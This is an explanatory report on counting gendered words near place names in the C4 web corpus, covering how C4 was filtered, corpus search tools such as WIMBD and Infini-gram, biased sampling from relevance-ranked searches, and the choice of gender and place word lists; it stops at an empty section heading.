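# Measuring gender imbalance in web training text: co-occurrence counts in C4 and correction for word frequency

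## What C4 contains and what a gender count can measure

Language models learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text, much of it copied from the public web. If that text mentions women more often near kitchens and men more often near garages, a model trained on it might repeat the pattern. Counting is the most direct way to check whether the text contains such a pattern. A researcher finds the passages in a collection that mention a kitchen and tallies the women's words (she, mother) and men's words (he, father) nearby. C4, short for the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is one of the collections researchers have studied most. It holds about 365 million English web pages, and anyone can download it.

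Su, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SPAGBias*, made such a count for 62 urban places, 43 public and 19 private, from bus stops to laundry rooms. They had tested six language models and found that the models associate particular places with one gender, such as kitchens with women and garages with men. They then checked whether the web text in C4 has the same associations.

### What a model does with the text

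Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model. The model predicts words in a very large body of text, the pre-training corpus, by assigning a probability to every candidate word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word actually written there gets a higher probability next time. Nobody has to label the text, so the web is a convenient source. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) report in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, produces about 20 terabytes of text a month.

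A model is expected to learn the gender imbalances in its text during pre-training. If sentences beginning "in the kitchen" continue with "she" twice as often as with "he", a model that gives "she" the higher probability there will make smaller errors on that corpus, so training moves it in that direction. Developers usually then train the model further on instructions and human ratings, which can weaken or strengthen the learned imbalance.

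A token is a unit of text as a program counts it, usually a word or a punctuation mark. A document, in C4, is the text from a single web address. Two terms co-occur when both appear in the same stretch of text, such as a sentence, a fixed number of words or a whole document.

Co-occurrence is a crude measure because it measures only which words appear near each other, not who is where. "She never set foot in the garage" adds one to the count of women's words near "garage". "He left her car in the garage" adds one to both the women's and the men's counts. Researchers use these counts anyway because they assume that, over many thousands of pages, misleading sentences will matter less than ordinary ones. Somebody has to read a sample of the pages to test that assumption.

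### From Common Crawl to C4

Common Crawl dates from 2007. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), its founders wanted to crawl the web much as Google did for its search engine, and to give others the kind of data that usually only large technology companies have. Common Crawl became one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI after OpenAI published its GPT-3 model in 2020.

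Raffel and colleagues, a team at Google, found that most of the text extracted from the raw archive was gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates rather than natural language. They filtered the April 2019 text with a series of simple rules.

One rule kept only pages that an automatic detector rated as English with a probability of at least 0.99. Other rules kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a period, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark, and removed pages with fewer than five sentences. Rules like these remove most headings, captions and price lists and keep running prose, which suits a count of pronouns because "he" and "she" seldom appear in a navigation menu.

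The team also deleted any line with the word "Javascript", because many pages carry a warning to switch it on. They deleted any page with a curly bracket, a sign of programming code, or with "lorem ipsum", the dummy text that designers use as filler. When a run of three sentences occurred more than once in the corpus, they kept only one copy.

Finally, they dropped every page that contained any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, engineers at the picture agency Shutterstock first drew up the list of over 400 words to clean up the suggestions in the company's search box. A single listed word removes the whole page, including every "she" and "he" on it, whereas the punctuation rule removes only the lines that lack a full stop.

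The Google team published scripts for rebuilding C4, but running them costs thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues put finished copies online at three levels of filtering and reported the size of each in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages from the April 2019 crawl, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocked-word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
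| C4 with all filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The general clean-up accounted for most of the removed text. The blocked-word list removed about 8 percent of the documents that had passed every other step, but those documents held about 21 percent of the tokens. These rounded figures imply an average of about 1,400 tokens for a page the list removed and 430 for a page that stayed. Long pages are presumably more likely to be removed because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

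Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured C4 again in *What's in My Big Data?*, using WIMBD, their toolkit for counting and searching in large corpora. They counted 364.9 million documents and 153.6 billion tokens. The token count is slightly lower than the earlier 156 billion, probably because the two teams split text into tokens by different rules. The median document has 227 tokens, roughly one long paragraph, and the longest has 101,898.

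No single website dominates C4. Elazar and colleagues counted 15.7 million internet domains in it, and the one with the most pages, the New York Times, supplies less than 0.05 percent of its pages. Google's patent site is the largest source by number of tokens.

Dodge and colleagues looked up the server locations of a sample of 175,000 C4 pages and found that 51.3 percent were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States. Server location is a rough guide to where a writer lives, but the difference is large. They also estimated that 92 percent of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, based on when the Internet Archive first recorded a sample of addresses. A gender count in C4 therefore mostly covers English prose from the 2010s, about half of it hosted in the United States.

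C4 has no exact duplicates, but Elazar and colleagues found clusters of pages generated from a template, such as pages on a reverse phone lookup site that differ mainly in the phone number. If such a template mentioned a mother and a kitchen, a simple count would record the pair once for every page.

### Whose pages the word list removed

Dodge and colleagues examined the pages that the blocked-word list removed. They drew 100,000 of these at random and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 of the groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups included pages on medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

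They then measured how strongly each of 22 search patterns for identity words, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, was associated with removal. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", had the strongest association. The researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned those two words, and judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Fifty pages is a small sample, so the percentages are imprecise, but it is hard to doubt that many harmless pages were removed.

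Removal rates differed most by dialect. A statistical model assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled. The word list removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. In the finished C4, 97.8 percent of documents are in the White-aligned group and 0.07 percent are in the African American group. The model was trained on tweets, which are a different kind of writing from web pages, so some of the labels must be wrong, but a fair amount of error would not eliminate a sevenfold difference in removal rates.

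A researcher counting gendered words in C4 cannot assume that the word list removed text about women and men evenly. The list includes the word "sex", so it removed pages about sex discrimination at work and sex education. It also removed some pages about infant care, a subject where one would expect many words referring to women. How far this shifts the balance around any given place is unknown, but a researcher could easily find out by running the same count on C4 and on the version made without the word list, which Dodge and colleagues also host.

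### Which models learned from C4

Google used C4 to train its T5 models and later the Switch Transformer, which Dodge and colleagues listed in 2021 among the largest English language models. Other datasets also include text from C4. Elazar and colleagues found that half of the unique documents in RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the training data for Meta's LLaMA model, come from C4.

Nobody outside the companies that built them can check what many other models were trained on. Elazar and colleagues complained in 2023 that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM-2 revealed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. Su and colleagues included GPT-4 among the six models they tested and acknowledge that C4 was not the only data source for all of them. They treat C4 as a sample of the kind of text such models learn from.

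There is some evidence that C4 resembles other web training text. Elazar and colleagues compared the 1,000 most common words in ten corpora and found that the lists for C4 and five other general collections, most of them web text, were quite similar. But the word "garage" could still appear near different words in each corpus, so a finding about C4 applies with most confidence to models trained on it.

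A match between text and model does not prove that one caused the other. Dodge and colleagues made this comparison for ethnicity. They put 294,000 multiple-choice questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model that other researchers had built from T5. Each question mentioned people of two ethnicities and asked, with no evidence either way, which of them had a good or bad quality, such as being a bad driver. The model favoured "Jewish" in 67.1 percent of cases and "Arab" in 37.0 percent.

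Dodge and colleagues then looked at C4 paragraphs containing either word and counted the positive and negative words around it. Positive words made up 73.2 percent of these words near "Jewish" and 65.7 percent near "Arab", a difference in the same direction as the model's. But the gap of 7.5 points shrank to 2.0 and 1.4 with two other lists of positive and negative words, and it disappeared in articles from Al Jazeera. They had also picked this pair partly because the model treated the two words differently. They present the result as a first step and say they have not shown a causal link.

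### Two imbalances and three yardsticks

"Women are under-represented in web text" can mean that women are mentioned less overall, or that they are mentioned more around some things than others, such as kitchens more than garages. A corpus can have either imbalance without the other. If words for men outnumbered words for women by exactly two to one near every place on a list, women would be mentioned less, but no place would be more "female" than any other. The stereotype would still be present if the totals were equal but words for women clustered around kitchens and words for men around garages.

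Researchers judge whether a count is unbalanced by comparing it with one of three standards. The first is equal shares, with women's and men's words at 50 percent each. The second is the corpus's base rate, meaning how often each gender's words occur in the whole corpus. The third is who actually spends time in the place in question.

Whether a count shows an imbalance depends on the baseline. Suppose 40 percent of all gender words in a corpus refer to women, and a researcher finds 1,000 gender words near "office", 450 of which refer to women. Women are under-represented relative to an even split, which would give them 500, but over-represented relative to the corpus base rate, which would give them 400. If a labour survey found that women hold 45 percent of office jobs, the count would show no imbalance relative to employment.

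Comparing each place with an equal split is the easiest method to explain, but it mixes the corpus's overall imbalance with the imbalance specific to each place. In the imagined corpus, a place with no special tie to either gender would show 40 percent women's words and be classed as male, as would nearly every other place. Comparing each place with the base rate shows which places appear with more women's words than expected from the corpus as a whole, which is what a researcher needs for the question about kitchens and garages. But it hides the overall imbalance, so every place could appear balanced even in a corpus with nine times as many men's words as women's.

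Real-world statistics are the hardest comparison to get, though they sound like the fairest. Su and colleagues looked for figures on their 62 places and concluded that comprehensive, authoritative data do not exist; they found only scattered numbers for a few strongly stereotyped places. Researchers would also have to choose what to measure (visitors, hours spent, or people employed there) and for which country and years, which for C4 would probably mean the United States in the 2010s. There is also little reason to expect text to reflect real-world proportions, since people write novels and advertisements as well as reports.

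The right standard depends on what the model is for. Su and colleagues distinguish normative tasks, where they think a model should stay neutral between the genders, from descriptive tasks, where it should reflect the facts. An even split is a natural standard for advising a city on whether to build a sports field, which is normative in their scheme. It would be inaccurate for a descriptive task such as describing the typical visitors to a beauty salon.

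Their own study uses three different baselines. They test the models' answers against an even split, with thirty answers for each place, correct the C4 counts for how frequent each gender's words are, and compare the models with real-world figures where they found them. Each baseline makes sense for its purpose, but the results cannot be compared directly. A model that answers "men" for the office 27 times out of 30 fails the even-split test whatever its training text contained, while the imagined corpus above leans towards men at the office on the raw count and towards women after correction. The model and the text have to be measured on the same scale before anyone can say whether the model exaggerates the text or copies it.

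## Searching a corpus too large to read

At 250 words a minute without stopping, a person would need more than 1,100 years to read C4. A program can count the gender words near "kitchen" by going through every page, or by looking up "kitchen" in an index and fetching only the pages that contain it. WIMBD, the toolkit from Elazar and colleagues, can do both. Su and colleagues used the index and fetched 100,000 documents for each of their 62 places. If more than 100,000 documents mention a place, the result depends on which ones the search returned.

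### Counting on every page

WIMBD counts with map-reduce, a standard method for dividing a large job among many processors. C4 comes as 1,024 compressed files of about 356,000 pages each. In the map step, each processor reads a file and records its counts, for instance 40 sentences with "kitchen" and a women's word and 30 with "kitchen" and a men's word. In the reduce step, the program adds up the counts from all the files.

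A tally for 62 places and two genders has only 124 numbers, so the program can keep it in memory and count exactly. Listing the most common ten-word sequences in C4 is harder because there are too many different sequences to store. For such cases, Elazar and colleagues use a table of fixed size. A hash function turns each sequence into a slot number, and the program adds one to that slot. Two sequences sometimes land in the same slot, and each count then includes the other's. The reported counts can therefore be too high but never too low, and a larger table reduces the error.

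They look for duplicate pages in a similar way, by comparing a short fingerprint of each page, because holding C4's text in memory would take over 800 gigabytes. As a check, they repeated the duplicate search on all ten corpora with a different random seed, and the counts for all of the more than 7 billion fingerprints were the same in both runs.

The team ran everything on a rented Google machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory, at $9.46 an hour. Their analyses typically used no more than 250 gigabytes; they chose the machine for its processors. These are some of the times and estimated costs they report for C4:

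| Analysis | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pages | 9 minutes | $1.40 |
| Most common single words | 9 minutes | $1.40 |
| Matches with a list of offensive terms and names for minorities | 3 hours 15 minutes | $31 |
| Most common ten-word sequences | 8 hours 44 minutes | $83 |
| Sentiment of sentences with words for gender, race or religion | 11 hours 41 minutes | $111 |
| All 22 analyses | 46 hours 52 minutes | $443 |

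The $31 analysis is the most similar to a gender count because it also compares every page with a list of words. A gender count would take longer, since it would also have to split the pages into sentences, but it should still cost tens or perhaps hundreds of dollars. A research group that can afford to test six language models can probably also pay to run the count on every page of C4.

### Looking pages up in an index

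An inverted index works like the index at the back of a book. For each word, it lists the documents that contain the word and the positions where it appears. To find documents with both "kitchen" and "she", the search engine keeps the documents that are on both words' lists. To find documents with either "kitchen" or "garage", it merges the two lists. It uses the positions to find phrases such as "laundry room", where the words must be next to each other and in that order. Building the index requires reading the whole corpus once, but later searches do not have to read it again.

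WIMBD uses the search engine Elasticsearch for this. PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, hosts WIMBD's search functions with a short description of each. One function counts the documents that contain a word or phrase, and another retrieves those documents. Both can also take a list of terms and look for documents that contain any of the terms or all of them. A separate function counts every occurrence of a single word, so a page that contains "kitchen" five times adds five to the count.

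Elazar and colleagues note that Elasticsearch was not designed for text collections of this size, so indexing one can take a few days, and keeping the index running is costly. The $443 in the table excludes the cost of hosting. They also note that the search finds only exact matches. A search for "kitchen" will miss a page that describes somebody cooking at the stove without using the word, and with Elasticsearch's default settings it will also miss "kitchens".

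A researcher can count the pages that contain both "kitchen" and "she" across the whole index without fetching any of them. But the two words may be a thousand words apart and unrelated. WIMBD's search functions can't require the words to share a sentence, so the researcher has to fetch the pages and check. Fetching millions of pages for every place word takes a long time, which is a reason to fetch only a sample.

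### From a page to a gender count

Su and colleagues applied the same procedure to places in C4, and *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 220 occupations in Dolma. Dolma is an open corpus of about three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI used to train its OLMo models.

For "kitchen", the procedure starts with a search for documents that contain the word. The researchers fetch 100,000 of them and split each into sentences, which Thaler and colleagues did with NLTK, a common Python package for processing text. A program then skips the sentences without "kitchen" and checks the rest against a list of words for women and a list of words for men.

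Most of the text fetched this way does not affect the result. If a story mentions a kitchen once, the program uses that one sentence and ignores the rest of the page. If the sentence is "The kitchen was cold", it adds to neither gender's count. A sample of 100,000 documents may therefore contain far fewer than 100,000 useful sentences, and the number will depend on the place being searched for. Pages on airports, for instance, may have fewer sentences about a particular man or woman than pages on bedrooms.

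The studies also differ in what they count. Su and colleagues count sentences that contain both the place and a gender word, while Thaler and colleagues' formula counts the gender words themselves. "She left her keys in her kitchen" counts once under the first method and three times under the second, which therefore gives more weight to text that repeats pronouns.

Su and colleagues fetched at most 6.2 million documents for their 62 places, or 1.7 percent of C4. The true number is probably lower, because one page can mention both a kitchen and a garage. Thaler and colleagues fetched up to 22 million. They say they chose 100,000 per occupation to balance computation against robustness, given the size of Dolma. Dolma has about twenty times as many tokens as C4, so on the figures above, comparing every page with a word list would have cost around $600.

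### Which 100,000 pages

The search engine returns at most 100,000 pages for each term. If only 80,000 pages mention a wine cellar, the researchers get all of them. "Kitchen" and "office" probably appear on millions of pages each, so the pages returned depend on whether the search engine orders matches by relevance, by their place in the index, or at random.

Elasticsearch orders results by relevance unless the user asks for something else. Its default formula gives a page a higher score the more often it contains the search word and the shorter it is. For a search on one word, the score is proportional to

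f / (f + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × L/A)),

where f is the number of times the word appears on the page, L is the length of the page and A is the average length of a page. The average C4 page has about 420 tokens. A page of 227 tokens with "kitchen" on it ten times has a value of 0.93, and a page of 2,000 tokens with one mention has 0.18, so the short page ranks far above the long one.

Relevance ranking suits someone who wants to read about kitchens, but it is a problem for a gender count because the first 100,000 results would be pages *about* kitchens, such as shop listings and renovation advice. A novel chapter in which somebody walks into a kitchen would come near the end. Elazar and colleagues also found large collections of C4 pages that repeat the same keywords in different orders, probably to attract search engines. These pages would also rank highly, and few are likely to contain ordinary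 sentences about people.

Index order is the order in which Elasticsearch stores the documents. By default, one request returns at most 10,000 results, so a user who wants 100,000 has to collect them in batches. *Paginate search results*, a guide from Elastic, the company that makes Elasticsearch, describes index order as the most efficient choice for going through all the results when their order does not matter. It also warns that batches can miss or repeat documents if the user sorts by a field in which several documents have the same value.

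Whether index order gives a fair sample depends on how the documents were loaded. If the pages were shuffled first, the first 100,000 matches would be close to a random draw. If pages from the same website were loaded together, a few large sites could supply much of the sample. Elasticsearch also complicates the order by dividing a large index into parts called shards. Elastic describes an older method for collecting results in bulk in which each batch contains documents from every shard.

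WIMBD's documentation does not specify the order in which search results are returned. The function that fetches documents has an option for how many to return, 10 by default, but PyPI's description of it mentions no option for their order. WIMBD also has a function that returns random documents. Its source code, copied on the site Rust Digger, shows that it draws from a stored list of all the documents in an index rather than from those that match a search. It also always fetches the text from an index of LAION, a collection of image captions, whichever index the user names, so it cannot produce a random sample of C4 pages that mention kitchens.

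A random draw works because every matching page has the same chance of being in the sample. Suppose N pages match, and they contain W women's words and M men's words near "kitchen". If a researcher draws n of the pages at random, the expected counts are (n/N) × W and (n/N) × M. The factor n/N cancels out of the women's share, W/(W + M). The sample will still differ a little from the full set by chance, but a researcher can estimate by how much.

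No such calculation is possible for pages picked by relevance. Suppose 2 million pages mention a kitchen, and 500,000 of them are shop pages on which women's words make up 40 percent of the gender words. On the other 1.5 million pages, mostly stories and blogs, the women's share is 60 percent. If all pages have equally many gender words, the overall share is 55 percent. But if the shop pages rank highest, the first 100,000 results give 40 percent, and kitchens seem more associated with men. Fetching 400,000 pages would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

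These percentages are invented, and the real difference could be small or go the other way. It may also vary between places. The sample might contain every match for "wine cellar" but only a few percent of the matches for "office". In that case, ranking places by their women's share would compare a complete set of matches with a small fraction of them.

Neither study's account of its method gives the order in which the search returned documents or the number that matched each term. A single query with WIMBD's counting function would have provided the number of matches. Thaler and colleagues have published their code, so a reader can look there for the query they used. Elasticsearch can give every match a random score, and sorting by that score would have made the first 100,000 results a random sample.

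### Indexes that count phrases

Several newer tools use other kinds of index. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine based on a suffix array, which is a sorted list of every position in the text. For example, the text "she left the kitchen and she sat down" gives eight sequences, each starting at a different word and running to the end. In alphabetical order, the two that begin with "she" are next to each other. To count a word or phrase, the program finds the first and last sequences that begin with it and counts all the sequences from one to the other. It finds each of the two by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 38 steps even for 200 billion tokens.

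The index stores positions rather than the sequences themselves and needs seven bytes per token, including the text. *Infini-gram* gives C4's size as 200 billion tokens, so an index of C4 would take about 1.4 terabytes. That token count is higher than WIMBD's, probably because *Infini-gram*'s tokenizer splits many words into pieces. Counting a phrase in RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

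A suffix array works well for exact phrases of any length. A researcher could use one to count "she was in the kitchen" and "he was in the kitchen" in the whole corpus rather than a sample. Each phrase covers only one way of saying it, but a list of fifty would cover a fair number of wordings, and the reader would know exactly what had been counted.

*Infini-gram* can also count combinations, such as "kitchen" with any of "she", "her" or "mother". Since June 2024, according to Infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024), users can set the maximum distance between the terms, in tokens, and the maximum frequency of a term. The engine marks each count as exact or approximate, and a word as common as "she" probably makes it approximate. Counting terms within a set distance comes closer to a gender count than WIMBD's document counts do, although that distance can still cross a sentence boundary.

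*Infini-gram mini* (Xu et al., 2025) saves space by using a compressed index, the FM-index. This index rearranges the characters of the text so that similar ones sit together and compress well, and the program can reconstruct any passage from it. Xu and colleagues indexed 83 terabytes of internet text in 99 days on one machine with 128 processor cores. With 137 such machines, it would take 19 hours. At the single-machine rate, one machine could index C4 in about a day.

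Xu and colleagues built their index on the raw bytes of the text, so it doesn't divide the text into words. A search for "she" also finds "shelf" and "washed", and a search for "he" finds every "the". Putting a space on both sides of the word solves that, but then the search misses "she" before a comma and "She" at the start of a sentence. A researcher would need to add up the counts for several versions of each gender word.

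*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes text written by a language model and shows which passages appear word for word in the model's training data. If a model writes that a woman was washing up in the kitchen, the tool can show whether that sentence appears in the corpus. It does not count how often "woman" and "kitchen" appear together.

| Tool | Type of index | What it can count |
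|---|---|---|
| WIMBD search | Inverted index | Documents with any or all of several words or phrases; occurrences of single words |
| Infini-gram | Suffix array | Occurrences of a phrase; combinations of terms within a set distance |
| Infini-gram mini | Compressed FM-index | Occurrences of any string of characters |
| OLMoTrace | Index of a model's training text | Nothing directly; it finds word-for-word matches with a model's output |

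### What a researcher can still use in 2026

Researchers have to fill in a form to get a key for WIMBD's search indexes, including the C4 index, according to Docs.rs' *wimbd 0.3.0*, the documentation for the toolkit's command-line program. The documentation was still online in June 2026, and PyPI still offered the search functions at the end of October. The server may not be running even if the download works, and a researcher would have to apply for a key to find out.

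The C4 index may hold the unfiltered version of the corpus. The description on PyPI lists 1,074 million documents for the index, which is nearly three times the 365 million in C4 and close to the 1.1 billion English pages from before most of the filtering. For three other corpora, the Pile, OpenWebText and OSCAR, the number of documents in the index is within 0.3 percent of the number that Elazar and colleagues counted in the corpus.

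If Su and colleagues searched that index, their counts may describe a much rougher collection of text than C4. They cite WIMBD and C4 but don't give the index's name or size. Anyone with a key could check by searching the index for "lorem ipsum", since C4's filters removed every page that contained it.

Researchers can use Infini-gram's hosted service without building their own index. In June 2026, Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* listed indexes for the training data of several OLMo models, each with about 4.6 trillion tokens. The 2024 paper also reports an index of C4, but the developers retire old indexes, and they replaced one version of Dolma in July 2024. A test query is the quickest way to check whether C4 is still available. The developers also warn that the service may be down at times and that some queries may fail.

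The newer compressed indexes mostly cover more recent text. As of July 2026, Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* included Common Crawl snapshots from 2025. The July 2025 snapshot has 2.4 billion documents and 9.0 terabytes of text, and its index is 4.0 terabytes. Anyone can query these indexes online or download them. Researchers could use them to check whether the associations of kitchens and garages in C4 also hold in web text six years newer, though that text has not been through C4's filters.

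Other groups have started to build their own indexes. *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world*, from the University of Graz, uses the same software to search 1.36 billion news articles from ten years, and it can count a word separately for each year. Gender counts from such an index could show change over time. C4 is poorly suited to this because it comes from a single crawl.

The most dependable option for C4 in late 2026 is to download the files and run the counts on every page. WIMBD's counting code is public and needs no key, and the researcher knows exactly which version of the corpus the counts cover. Because the counts include every matching page, they don't depend on a search engine's ranking.

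## Choosing the gender words, the places and activities, and the distance between them

A researcher first has to choose which words stand for women and men, which words stand for places and activities, and how close together they must be to count. These choices can change the result. If the gender words include "king" and "queen", for example, the program will count mattress sizes on hotel pages as mentions of men and women near the word "bedroom".

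### Words for women and men

Su and colleagues used fifteen words for each gender in their count of C4:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | she, her, hers, herself | he, him, his, himself |
| Family | mother, daughter, sister, wife, aunt, niece, grandmother, granddaughter | father, son, brother, husband, uncle, nephew, grandfather, grandson |
| General | woman, girl, female | man, boy, male |

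Every word has a counterpart on the other list, and most are unlikely to be misinterpreted. The pronouns probably account for most of the matches, because "he" and "she" are much more common than words like "nephew" and "niece".

The gender word lists for C4 have no plurals, so "The men meet at the mosque on Fridays" adds nothing to either count if the program matches whole words. People often use plurals to generalise about a gender, so the count may leave out some of the most openly stereotyped sentences. Leaving out plurals also makes the count harder to compare with the models' answers, because Su and colleagues asked the models to choose between "men" and "women".

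The list of gender words also leaves out first names and informal words such as "mom", "dad" and "guy", so neither "Mom was in the kitchen" nor "Maria was in the kitchen" counts. Adding names would bring in many more sentences, but somebody would have to assign a gender to each name. Some names are used for both women and men, and some, such as Jordan and Chelsea, are also places.

People who write about themselves often give no sign of their gender. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked language models for short stories about workers whose gender the prompt specified. Of these stories, 15.9 percent were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. The percentage in web text will differ, but blogs and reviews contain many sentences like "I cleaned the kitchen".

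Su and colleagues acknowledge that their study treats gender as two categories. Their count omits non-binary people whom writers call "they". Adding a third list that includes "they" would not solve this, because a simple word count cannot distinguish singular "they" from plural "they".

Writers also sometimes use male words for everyone, as in "Each driver must lock his car". *Gender Bias in BERT* (2023), which uses a list of 685 gender terms, notes that some terms have a female form but people usually use the male form for all genders. It also acknowledges that some of the terms on its list are disputable.

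A longer list of gender words matches more mentions of people but also produces more false matches. Gadhia and colleagues searched for nearly 60 words for each gender, including plurals, titles and informal family words, in a set of instructions and answers used to train the OLMo 3 models. They counted 2.41 million uses of words for women and 2.24 million uses of words for men, a difference of 7.7 percent. They warn that these totals are upper bounds because words like "miss" and "pop" have other meanings. For example, a co-occurrence count would treat "I miss my old kitchen" as a mention of a woman near a kitchen.

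*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, shows how much the list can matter. The researchers gave models openings such as "The carpenter was a" and looked at the probability of each gender word coming next. They had 12 words for women and 12 for men, and calculated a score for each of 76 occupations:

bias = log (total probability of the women's words / total probability of the men's words)

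A score of zero means balance. The researchers then averaged the absolute values of the scores to measure how strongly each model linked occupations with gender. The average was substantially lower when they used only "male" and "female" than when they used the full list, although the models and occupations were the same. One possible reason is that "The carpenter was a male" is an unusual sentence, so scores based on those two words may be a poor guide to how a model continues ordinary text.

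The Gopher result is about a model's probabilities, not corpus counts. But corpus counts could change in a similar way, because "male" and "female" appear in different kinds of web text, such as product descriptions and police reports, from "he" and "she".

### Lists that researchers copy from one another

Seed words are the words that stand for a concept in such a test. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists of seed words from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier research. The reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list.

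One study tested six lists of words associated with women on book reviews from the website Goodreads. It used word embeddings, which represent each word as a series of numbers so that words from similar contexts have similar numbers, to measure how close each list was to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in reviews of history and biography. A researcher comparing the two genres could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the list. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because one list consisted of stereotypically female jobs, such as nanny and receptionist.

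Antoniak and Mimno also found word lists that contained the association a researcher might want to test. One list of words for domestic work included "mom" and "mum" as well as "kitchen" and "laundry", so anyone who used it to test whether women's words appear near housework words would find a link partly because some women's words were on the housework list.

The opposite mistake is to put places on a list of gender words. The women's words in *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) include "hairsalon", "convent", "hen" and "viagra". With such a list, text that mentions a convent but no woman could be counted as placing women near a convent. Antoniak and Mimno trace a list with the same opening words, in the same order, to a paper from 2018. They measured how well pairs of lists separated women's from men's words in Wikipedia articles, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2018 list and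 its male counterpart scored 0.375, while a pair of short lists with pronouns and family words scored 0.909. The lists Su and colleagues used are much closer to the short ones.

The word lists in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) contain simpler errors. "Wife" is on the men's lists and "husband" is on the women's lists. In one pair of lists, "husband" is a women's word but "Husband", capitalized, is a men's word, which looks like a slip.

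Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers find out where a word list came from, examine its words, compare its results with those from other lists, and publish the list with the reasons for choosing it. Su and colleagues published their lists but report results for only one pair. Comparing several lists in C4 would add little computing time, since a program can check each page against all of them in one pass. A researcher could try pronouns alone, the fifteen words, and the fifteen words with plurals and "mom" and "dad". If kitchens are associated more with women using one list and more with men using another, the result depends too much on the choice of words.

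### Places with more than one meaning

Su and colleagues chose their 62 places using map legends, books on urban planning and how language models interpret place names. The public places include those for transport, leisure, shopping and health care. The private ones are parts of a home, such as the laundry room, terrace and wine cellar. They left out rural and suburban places and did not subdivide places, for example into managers' and employees' offices.

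Several of the names are common words with other meanings:

| Word | Place | Other meanings |
|---|---|---|
| study | a room in a home | a piece of research; to learn |
| park | a public green space | to leave a car somewhere; a surname |
| bank | a branch where customers go | the company; the side of a river |
| square | an open space in a town | a shape; part of a unit, as in "square feet" |
| stall | a stand at a market | a toilet cubicle; to delay |

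"Study" may be the worst of these because web pages probably use the word far more often for research than for a room with a desk. A program that labels parts of speech can remove "She wants to study law", where "study" is a verb, but not "every woman in the study", where it is a noun and even follows "in the". "Yard", one of the private places, has a similar problem on sports pages, where "He threw a 30-yard pass" may count as a man in a yard.

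Some of the names also overlap. The list includes "park", "amusement park" and "industrial park", as well as "gym", a public place, and "home gym", a private one. Unless the program matches the longer names first, a sentence about a home gym will count towards both "gym" and "home gym".

Other names are too specific. Few people write "private car" when they mean a car, and most Americans say "movie theater" instead of "cinema", the term on the list. The counts for such places may therefore come from unusual sentences.

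The same ambiguity affects the models less, because Su and colleagues asked who was more likely to be *found in* a place, which makes it fairly clear that "study" means a room. If the models and C4 disagree about the study, the reason may be that the C4 count includes uses of "study" that mean a research paper.

### Activities and who performs them

Activities are harder to count than places. Writers usually call a kitchen a "kitchen", but they may describe cooking as "making dinner" or "frying an egg". The program also has to recognise "cooks", "cooked" and "cooking" as forms of the same verb, and distinguish them from "a cook", which is a person.

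A count of activities also has to identify who performs them. In "Her husband cooked for her", a man is cooking, but two of the three gender words refer to a woman. "She never cooks" would be counted as linking a woman with cooking, although it means the opposite. Negation is a problem for places too, but a sentence about a woman not being in the garage still connects her with it to some extent.

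A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, can solve part of this. It marks "husband" as the subject of "cooked", so a researcher can count only gender words that are the verb's subject. It also links "never" to "cooks", so the researcher can set negated sentences aside. Parsing takes much longer than matching words and is less reliable on untidy text. A sensible compromise is to match words first, then parse only the sentences that contain both an activity and a gender word.

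Grammar also helps to separate people who use a place from people who are just near it. *Guilt by Association* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, includes prompts for both, such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". A co-occurrence count would not distinguish "She shopped at the store" from "She walked past the store".

Su and colleagues used a related method, semantic role labelling, to identify who acts and who is acted upon in stories by GPT-4. They did not apply it to C4, so they could not use it to compare women's and men's roles in the stories with those in the web text.

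In *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, Sabir and Sharma (2025) tested verbs and objects separately. With ChatGPT's help, they wrote 837 sentence templates, such as one in which a chef says that a recipe "was crafted by" him or her. Three people corrected the sentences and marked the verb, the object and the occupation connected with the pronoun, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had performed poorly on this task.

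They then scored the sentences with GPT-2 and five sets of word embeddings. The objects leaned towards women in all five sets, but the verbs leaned towards men in only three. The result for verbs is therefore weak, and neither result comes from counting text. Still, a researcher studying cooking in C4 has good reason to count "recipe" and "cooked" separately before combining them.

### One sentence, a fixed window or a whole page

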